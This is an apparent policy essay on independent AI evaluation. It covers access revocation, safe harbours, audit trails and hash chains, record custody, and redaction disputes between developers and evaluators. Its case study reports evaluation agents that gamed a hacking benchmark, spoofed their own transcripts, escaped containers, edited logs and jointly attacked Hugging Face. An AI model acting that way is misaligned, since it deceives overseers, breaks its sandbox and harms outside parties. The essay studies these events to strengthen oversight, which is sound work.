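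The stolen key worked only on public models, which the attacker could have paid to use anyway. Three weeks of access to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. METR separates these levels of access, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes an internal system that checks permission for every request to a model. Separate keys let either side cancel one without stopping unrelated work. If a whole team shares a single key, the team can lose much of a four-day test when that key is cancelled.

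In May, METR learned from a tip that attackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. One of the services it switched off had a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some that came from sensitive models and should not have been there. METR restored this service a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data, but its mistake is a good argument for having a second person check a service before anyone switches it back on.

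METR promptly reported the theft to the developer whose key it was. Other evaluators may hesitate to report a leak if they expect to lose their contract. Developers should therefore promise in the contract that an evaluator who reports a leak at once will get a replacement key as soon as the leak is closed, unless the leak reveals serious negligence. Developers would be safer because they would hear about leaks sooner.

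### Revocation as leverage

A developer that can cut off a thief within minutes can do the same to an evaluator whose draft it dislikes, though it may influence the evaluator without ever doing so. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". OpenAI did not have to threaten METR and Redwood Research for a similar concern to affect their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

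*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* considers resources fully under an evaluator's control only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. By that standard, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, while a developer's free credits count only partly.

Evaluators can also refuse to proceed. SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate, and Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But developers have more power, because they can release a model without an evaluator, who cannot test an unreleased model without access from the developer.

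### Limits on the developer's power

The first protection is to require written grounds from the developer. The contract can list acceptable grounds, such as a leaked credential, an agent acting outside its scope or a serious breach of confidentiality. The developer then has to state which one applies and supply evidence that an arbitrator can check. But if the list includes "any breach of these terms", the developer can wait for a trivial mistake and cite that when an unwelcome draft arrives.

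Even clear grounds for withdrawing access can be hard to apply. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models in areas including safety, and said this was standard in the industry. According to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*, Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer can therefore treat evaluation separately from other uses of its models, but in this case Anthropic also decided which uses counted as evaluation.

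*Notice* gives an evaluator time to finish its work or challenge the decision. Requiring it would have made no sense in either the METR or the Anthropic case, since every hour of delay could have cost money or harmed an outsider. The contract needs an exception for emergencies, but a developer will be tempted to use it for everything. To limit this, an emergency revocation could expire after 48 hours unless the developer confirms its grounds in writing. The notice rule should cover the engagement as a whole but not one person's credentials, because a dishonest employee could use the warning to copy files.

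A *guaranteed access window* protects evaluators from losing time to interruptions. The developer promises a number of working days with the model, and days without access don't count toward the total, whoever caused the interruption. This would have given evaluators back the time they lost to Anthropic's halt without making the halt harder to call. However, the developer has to keep the same checkpoint available for longer, which uses computing power, and may have to choose between postponing a release and releasing the model before the evaluator has finished. Even a long fixed term, such as the four months Apollo has at OpenAI, offers little protection if the developer can end it early without cause.

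The best way to protect findings the evaluator has already made is for its rights to keep its evidence and publish to *survive* the end of the engagement. The developer then can't suppress those findings by revoking access, so it gains less by doing so. The evaluator would still have to respect confidentiality and redact dangerous details. But surviving rights don't protect findings it has yet to make. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's plan to publish two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and another mainly on evaluations and internal use. If the first is critical, Apollo will still need OpenAI's cooperation for the second.

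*Disclosure of every revocation* would help outsiders see patterns that no single case can show. Suppose a developer revokes access in three of ten engagements, and all three are among the four in which the evaluator had just sent a critical draft. If the drafts and revocations were unrelated, the chance of this would be one in 30. Outsiders can do this calculation only if they know about the routine revocations as well as the suspicious ones. Publication should wait until the leak is closed. METR told the developer at once and the public about five months later, but 30 days would usually be enough.

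None of this prevents a developer from quietly not inviting an evaluator back. An agreement that covers several releases would make that harder. A developer could also list in each system card the evaluators that tested its previous model but not the current one, and let those evaluators add a sentence of explanation.

### Safe harbours

Researchers who test public models without a contract have even less protection. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for AI research, or promises not to punish people who follow stated rules, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith. They argued that this was not enough because the company could still suspend a researcher's account, so they added a technical safe harbour to protect access.

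The risk of account suspension can strongly deter researchers from testing a model's safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that researchers often had no formal way to get a justification for a suspension or to appeal it, and that many needed the same accounts for other work. A researcher who tested one model's safeguards could therefore lose the tools for an unrelated project.

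The main objection is that good-faith testing can look exactly like an attack. Someone who asks a model a hundred times for help with a weapon may be measuring its safeguards or trying to get past them. Longpre and colleagues suggest reviewing researchers in advance, or at least reviewing suspensions that seem unfair. Advance review is safer for the developer, but unless someone else does the reviewing, the developer is again choosing its own evaluators.

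Adoption of safe harbours has been limited. Lucas Mearian reported in Computerworld in 2024 that OpenAI had responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Other companies had suspended researchers' accounts or changed their terms to discourage some kinds of testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer, including OpenAI, offered comprehensive protection.

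In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour that any organisation can adopt for AI testing. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy, then four years old, of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted HackerOne's terms. Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers and policymakers that month to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practice.

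A developer that ends a contracted evaluation should not also close the evaluator's ordinary customer accounts, unless the evaluator has misused them. The evaluator would lose access to unreleased models and internal records, but it could still test publicly available systems and report what it found.

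## Recording the runs and keeping the evidence

After an evaluator's access ends, the evaluator usually can't resolve a doubt about a run by repeating it. The developer may have replaced the checkpoint or, after an accident, restricted access to it. OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the outside investigators could not query it and had to work from records. An *audit trail* is the time-ordered record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what and how a result arose.

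The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. With good records, a reviewer can reproduce the scoring of an agent evaluation exactly, but can repeat the runs only approximately because the same setup rarely produces the same transcript twice.

### What the audit trail should contain

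| Record | What to include | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint, system prompt, and which safeguards were off | Whether the report describes the model that customers will use |
| Harness version | The exact code, tools and instructions | Whether a change of harness explains a change in score |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, number of attempts, and limits on tokens, time and money | Whether a limit ended runs that might have succeeded |
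| Full transcripts | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, with the time of each action | How the agent got its result |
| Tool and network logs | The commands the machine executed and the connections it made, recorded where the agent can't reach them | Whether the transcript matches what happened |
| Scoring decisions | Each score, who gave it, under which rule, and any later change | Whether the scorer followed the plan |
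| Excluded runs | The transcript, the reason and the person who decided | Whether the exclusions favour one side |
| Human interventions | Restarts, hints, approvals and answers to the agent's questions | Whether the agent did the work alone |
| Access changes | Who gained or lost access to the model, environment and logs, and when | Who could have altered the result |

The evaluator can't inspect a closed model's weights to confirm which checkpoint it tested, but the developer could give it a hash of the weights before testing. If they later disagree about which model ran, the developer can let an arbitrator recompute the hash. If an AI model did the scoring, the audit trail should include its instructions and the results of comparing its scores with human judgements on a representative sample, a check the International Network recommends.

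The time of each action is much easier to record during a run than to reconstruct afterward. OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack gave only approximate start and end times for each run, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had to find points where an agent had seen the time, for example by running the command that prints the date, and estimate the times in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Agents in the attack copied one another's methods within hours, so an error that large could make a copy appear to predate the original.

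### Who should keep the records

A party should not be the only keeper of records that could embarrass it. It can mislead a reviewer without actively destroying anything, by being slow to find a file, handing over a flattering selection, or letting a routine deletion go ahead. Even an honest sole keeper can't prove that it left the records alone.

A transcript in which an agent plans sabotage reflects badly on the developer, while one in which the agent gets onto the open internet may reflect badly on whoever built the environment. Nobody knows before the runs which party the records will embarrass, so the custody arrangement has to protect the records from both.

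| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Secrets stay on its own systems | It can select or delete evidence about its own product | Informal trials that nobody will cite |
| Evaluator alone | The developer can't suppress the evidence | The evaluator can hide its own mistakes | Tests of public models with private tasks |
| Both | Each copy exposes changes to the other | Thieves have two targets, and both parties may want to hide a shared mistake | Most pre-release tests |
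| Escrow agent | It has no stake in the result and can outlast the engagement | It costs money and can't tell whether a deposit is complete | Records too sensitive for one party to hold |

A sensible default is for the evaluator and the developer to each keep a copy of the run records, but two common arrangements prevent this. An evaluator with private tasks may ask the developer for zero data retention, which leaves the developer without a copy. An evaluator working on the developer's premises may have to leave every file there. In either case, a third party can hold the second copy in escrow.

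The escrow agent does not need to read what it stores. The evaluator can encrypt the records and divide the key into three shares, one each for itself, the developer and an arbitrator, so that any two shares open the files. Neither the developer nor the evaluator can then open the files alone, but either can open them with the arbitrator's agreement, even if the other objects. The contract should list the reasons for which the arbitrator may agree, such as a disputed score or a suspected accident.

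A custodian that can't read the records deposited with it could store empty files for years without knowing. Someone with clearance should therefore open a small random sample when the records arrive. The records should also arrive during the runs, because a party that deposits them at the end has had time to edit them.

### A hash chain

A hash can show whether anyone has changed a finished file. A *hash chain* does the same for a log that is still growing. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so every new hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

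Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy rule shows how the chain works. Each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous entry's code by 31, adding the number of tokens the run used, in thousands, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

| Entry | What happened | Tokens (thousands) | Calculation | Code (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
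| 1 | Agent failed the task | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Agent failed the task | 538 | 31 × 412 + 538 = 13,310 | 349 |
| 3 | Agent escaped its environment | 275 | 31 × 349 + 275 = 11,094 | 127 |
| 4 | Agent failed the task | 690 | 31 × 127 + 690 = 4,627 | 639 |

That evening the operator sends the latest code, 639, to the reviewer. A week later the operator deletes the embarrassing third entry. The last run now follows entry 2, so its code becomes the remainder of 31 × 349 + 690, which is 542. The reviewer recalculates the chain, gets 542 instead of 639, and knows that somebody has changed the log. The reviewer would also notice if the operator had changed only the second run's tokens from 538 to 338, because the final code would be 860.

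The toy rule is easy to defeat because an operator who deleted entry 3 could restore the 639 by changing the last run's tokens from 690 to 787. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, uses every character of the entry, including the description of what happened. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different log with the same hash.

The reviewer needs a copy of the code because an operator who held the log and all the codes could rewrite an entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. The reviewer can use the latest code to detect any entry that the operator later changes, deletes, inserts or moves. That code doesn't protect entries written after it was sent, so the harness should send codes automatically every few minutes. Sending them doesn't compromise confidentiality, because a real hash is a short string that reveals practically nothing about a long log.

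Frequent hashes would have helped the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the contents but could not rule it out. If the server had been sending hashes of the board to a separate system, the investigators could have checked whether any message written before the agents gained those rights had been altered.

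A hash chain can't detect an event that was never logged. Suppose the operator switches off logging, makes a fifth run and dislikes the result. The log still contains four entries, the last code is still 639, and every check passes. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it.

The parties can make unlogged runs harder to hide by having the reviewer's system issue a number before each run. A number without a transcript points to a missing run. An operator who wants to hide a failure has to skip the number before knowing whether the run will fail, which removes most of the benefit of skipping it. The developer's token count can reveal runs for which nobody requested a number.

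### How long to keep the records and who may delete them

A deleted transcript can't leak. METR's security documentation lists "short data retention" among the methods it has used to protect information from developers.

Evidence of an accident can be months old before anyone looks for it. Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests in July 2026 and found that the earliest run to reach a real organisation dated from April. OpenAI found that its agents first wrote a file on the Artifactory server on 20 April and first asked one another for help on 12 May, but it did not connect them with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Deleting everything after 60 days would have erased all of this evidence before anyone knew it was important.

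Existing rules on how long to keep records vary widely. In the United States, auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, under rules adopted after Arthur Andersen shredded Enron documents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should keep their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The American rule is the closest model for an AI evaluation, because it applies to the outside auditor and covers the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. The European rules apply to the companies that make or use the systems, so a private contract still has to specify what the evaluator keeps.

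Seven years may be longer than necessary for a model that its developer replaces within months. A reasonable contract might require keeping full transcripts for three years or until a year after the developer stops offering the model, whichever is later. The report, the scoring records and the hashes take up little space and contain fewer secrets, so the parties can keep them indefinitely. Secrecy also matters less once a model is on sale, because competitors can then test it themselves.

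Storage costs are a poor reason to delete transcripts early. The Hugging Face investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each were five million tokens long, at four bytes per token, they would occupy about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading them was much more expensive than storing them would be. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits for AI analysis.

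A transcript from a hacking or biology test with the safeguards off may contain a working method of attack. Whoever keeps the records can store such passages offline, under separate encryption, and delete them earlier than the rest. If each entry in a hash-chained log holds a hash of the transcript instead of the transcript itself, the keeper can delete the transcript without breaking the chain, and anyone with a surviving copy can still prove that it is genuine. The keeper should record the deletion in a new log entry that names the people who approved it.

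The developer and the evaluator should each need the other's approval to delete shared evidence, with the arbitrator ruling on disagreements. All routine deletion should stop when either reports an accident or disputes a result. The approval rule has to cover emergency repairs too. On 20 July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled machines that it knew the agents had compromised and began to rebuild the cluster. That was sensible containment, but reinstalling a machine overwrites what is on it, so somebody should copy the contents first. OpenAI had taken this precaution on 5 July, when it preserved the storage of a compromised Artifactory server.

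### METR's audited controls

An evaluator that keeps sensitive records can ask an outside auditor to examine how it protects them. A common format for these audits is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed for service providers. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, the firm Insight Assurance examined the platform METR uses to run its evaluations, including the stored logs and database of runs.

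Several of the controls separate duties. Nobody at METR may approve their own change to the platform's software, and each approved change leaves a permanent record. Staff get only the access their role requires, and METR reviews that access every quarter. When someone leaves, their access must end within three days. These rules would make it harder for a single engineer to alter the platform unnoticed.

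The report is Type 1, which means it covers the design of the controls on a single date, in this case 1 August 2025. The auditor, who signed it on 16 December, concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, but did not test whether they did. For a Type 2 report, an auditor would test how the controls worked over several months.

The audit also had a narrow scope. It excluded Amazon Web Services (which hosts the platform), METR's developer sandboxes, and its non-production accounts. The controls in the report would probably not have covered the personal server from which an attacker stole METR's key in March 2026. The auditor applied only the criteria for security. SOC 2 has a separate category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate and is closer to what a reviewer of evaluation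 results wants to know. The logs that the report mentions keeping for at least a year are of malware alerts, not transcripts. A developer or funder could reasonably ask METR for a Type 2 report that adds processing integrity.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had built the models, run the agents and kept the records, and its own conduct was in question. METR and Redwood's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

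OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they collaborated or concealed what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded.

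#### How the investigators found the missing records

During the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also supplied a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The board was a separate record of the same events, so the investigators could use it to check the transcripts.

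The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched more simply for any transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They identified a likely author for six more and found no author for one. If the transcripts had included the authors of only 95% of messages, a sample with at most one message without an identified author would have occurred about 4% of the time. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they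 covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The first selection missed most of the evidence, and the investigators could measure the gap only because they had the board. The selection need not have been dishonest, since anyone investigating a break-in would start with transcripts that mention it. The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the limitations. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting the data would take a long time. It deserves credit for changing course after its own test confirmed the problem, but the decision was OpenAI's, and a company with more to hide could have refused to provide the data.

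A permanent incident log would give investigators a better starting point than files a company selects after an accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work.

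#### Transcripts the agents had falsified

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To complete a task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they looked for ways to fake the transcripts.

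Some agents broke out of their containers and intercepted their own commands, so the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. The investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to detect.

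These transcripts would have passed any check for later editing, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. A reviewer could expose such an entry by comparing it with a log kept outside the machine the agent controls. Agents also edited log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, which came from a separate logging system. METR argued in October that tools for observing agents should be treated as security-critical infrastructure.

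#### What the investigators could not check

Without access to the main model, the investigators could not test what would have changed its behaviour. They also could not confirm OpenAI's account, which they did not see before publication. According to that account, on 27 June responders to a security alert found agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The investigators' agreed scope did not allow them to examine that decision.

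The AI agents that read the transcripts for the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. In one case, an agent in the transcripts had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

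Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised the terms of the investigation. One objected that using a participating model as an analyst would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. That seems right, and a different company's model would have been a better choice if OpenAI had allowed one. Another commenter denied that the report was independent at all, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. OpenAI's control over scope and access is a serious limitation, but this objection goes too far, because the investigators measured the gaps in OpenAI's evidence, published the result and obtained better data.

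#### What they concluded

The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack grew out of the effort to fool the scorer, and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

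Some of these conclusions are better supported than others. The number of agents on the board rests on two records that the investigators could compare. The account of the agents' motives relies more on passages that Sol selected and summarised. The finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people is the least certain, because it depends on Sol finding little evidence of deception. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and a later search designed to find them still missed some.

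## Reviewing, redacting and signing off the report

Before METR and Redwood published their analysis of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. According to Reuters, the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. That may well be right, but readers can't tell which edits corrected mistakes and which softened uncomfortable findings.

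A sign-off is a named party's recorded approval of something specific. "Approving the report" involves four decisions, though evaluators and developers often speak of it as one.

### Four approvals

| Approval | Who should hold it | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | A reviewer who neither ran nor scored the tests | "I checked these records in this way, and the conclusions follow from them." |
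| Check for factual errors | The developer's engineers | "The report describes our model and systems correctly, except for the errors we list." |
| Check for confidential or dangerous details | The developer for its secrets; the evaluator, with an outside specialist, for dangers | "Everything we removed falls under a ground in the contract." |
| Decision to publish | The head of the evaluator | "These are our findings, and this is what we had to leave out." |

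The developer's engineers should check the facts, because they know which checkpoint they served and how the safeguards work. They should send corrections in writing, with evidence, and let the evaluator decide whether to accept them. Their signature doesn't mean they agree with the conclusions.

A sentence can be factually correct and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested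 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An engineer checking facts would have approved Anthropic's wording, since 1.97 is less than 2, so the objection had to come from a technical reviewer with the private figures.

The developer shouldn't decide alone which details are dangerous, because it could call details dangerous when they are merely embarrassing. It can raise a concern, and the evaluator can then ask a specialist who has no stake in the report.

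The technical review should happen before the developer sees a draft. The evaluator then has an approved version to compare with the final one, and can list any conclusion that changed after the developer commented. If the developer sees the draft first, the reviewer may never learn what the evaluator originally concluded.

Every check also needs a deadline. According to Constantin, one of the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 gives developers time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable when a report describes a weakness an attacker could use, but less so for a finding nobody can exploit, such as a high rate of cheating. An open-ended delay could also keep a warning private until after the model's release. A contract could allow ten working days for comments and 30 more for repairs to exploitable weaknesses, and let the evaluator publish if the developer hasn't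 replied by then.

### What a reviewer can learn from a sample

A technical reviewer rarely has time to read every transcript, so she re-scores a random sample. If 5% of an evaluator's several thousand scores are wrong, re-scoring 30 randomly chosen runs gives her about a 79% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^30). Re-scoring 60 raises that to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer samples a small fraction of the runs. Her chances are slightly better in a smaller evaluation. If 15 of 300 runs have wrong scores, she has about an 80% chance of finding an error with a sample of 30 and about a 97% chance with a sample of 60.

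It also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. A reviewer who notices only two-thirds of errors has about a 64% chance of catching at least one if she reads 30 transcripts, and about an 87% chance if she reads 60.

Reviewers are most likely to break the assumption that they choose each run separately and at random. A faulty scoring script tends to score every attempt at a task incorrectly. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 60 tasks with five attempts each, and the 15 errors are all the attempts at three of the tasks. A reviewer who draws 30 runs at random from the full list still has an 80% chance of finding an error. But it's quicker to learn six tasks than 30, so she may pick six tasks at random and read all five attempts at each. She reads the same number of transcripts, but her chance of finding an error drops to about 28%, because at least one of the three faulty tasks has to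 be among her six.

A reviewer who finds no errors in a sample of runs can sign a statement that the error rate is likely below a certain level, but not that the scores are correct. If the sample has 60 runs, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. With 30 runs, the limit rises to about 10% at the same confidence level.

A random sample can also easily miss a single important run. If the agent escaped its environment in one of the 300 runs and the scorer missed it, a sample of 60 would have a one-in-five chance of including that run. The reviewer should also read every run on which a main finding depends, such as each recorded success at a dangerous task. She should report those results separately, because mixing hand-picked runs with random ones would distort the estimated error rate.

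A report can compare models wrongly even when its scores are correct. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to give confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 may be no better. The reviewer should refuse to sign a report that ranks the two models on that evidence. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose to what extent people checked any automated scoring, and the report can easily state this from the reviewer's sample.

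### How much of the text developers control

OpenAI had unusually broad control over METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with developers in METR's other published arrangements. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and was not meant for approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

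The published text supports METR's account, since it includes the model's record rate of cheating and all three time-horizon values, from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a worse finding, because METR's overall judgement was fairly reassuring. The communications team's role is also hard to justify, because its staff are responsible for the company's reputation. If the review was only about confidentiality, OpenAI could have left it to lawyers and security engineers, who can recognise trade secrets.

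When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, the two organisations write separate documents. Anthropic writes a report on the risks of its own models, and METR reads a version with fewer or no redactions and publishes its opinion under its own name. Each organisation is therefore responsible for its own claims, and Anthropic can't weaken METR's criticism by rewriting it. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

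METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an evaluator can document its work. METR received an unredacted report dated 11 February 2026 and another version on 3 March. It published a review of each version, and each review has an appendix describing the review process and the differences between the two reviews. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak without further analysis, and thought that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could recognise when it was being tested. Since both reviews are public, readers can check whether METR softened its criticism between them.

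SecureBio states in writing that developers may point out confidential business information in a draft but may not redact unfavourable findings. To decide which biological details are dangerous, it uses a reference set called BioTIER, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Otherwise, a developer could quote an evaluator's statement that it found no serious risk and omit the next sentence, in which the evaluator complained that it had only four days for the evaluation.

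SecureBio's review of a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report will test SecureBio's rule on model assessments, because the review falls in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, where an evaluator needs approval to publish. A review of a chapter may not count as a model assessment. But if Anthropic could block publication of the whole review, it could suppress every unfavourable finding without redacting any.

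### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators see more than earlier testers did, so developers have more to lose from what evaluators publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

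Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators already known to it that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, although it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

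OpenAI's reply leaves open what counts as confidential. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define anything an outside tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Under a definition that broad, a right to redact confidential information lets the developer remove any finding from the report, which makes it almost as powerful as a right to approve the report. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the definition as carefully as the right to redact.

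The agreements that followed gave evaluators more freedom than the companies had reportedly wanted. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR needs no prior approval, but Anthropic can redact some information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as examples. OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research followed in November.

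| Agreement | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic | Narrowly defined material, but not findings on risks, incidents or practices | It can question a redaction publicly without revealing the content |
| Transluce with OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
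| Apollo Research with OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as evaluator, and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. A developer can grant this right without revealing any secrets. The right also slightly discourages redactions, because the evaluator can tell readers about each one.

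The restriction on internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce has editorial control of its report but can publish results only on released models. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so investigators under the same restriction could have published very little. OpenAI could reasonably keep such results private for a time, since an unreleased model may reveal the company's plans, but the contract should set an end date for the restriction.

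Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The committee is a better judge of these disputes than the communications team because it oversees safety, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance, so an outside arbitrator would be more convincing.

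### Trade secrets and editorial independence

Developers have a good case for some control over what evaluators publish. They would share much less with evaluators who could publish everything, which would make the evaluations worse. METR, itself an evaluator, considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidentally disclosed intellectual property.

AI developers can also argue that disclosing some of their secrets would be dangerous. Anthropic told METR that it removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment of its research because the confidential details could help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that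 explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR had warned about.

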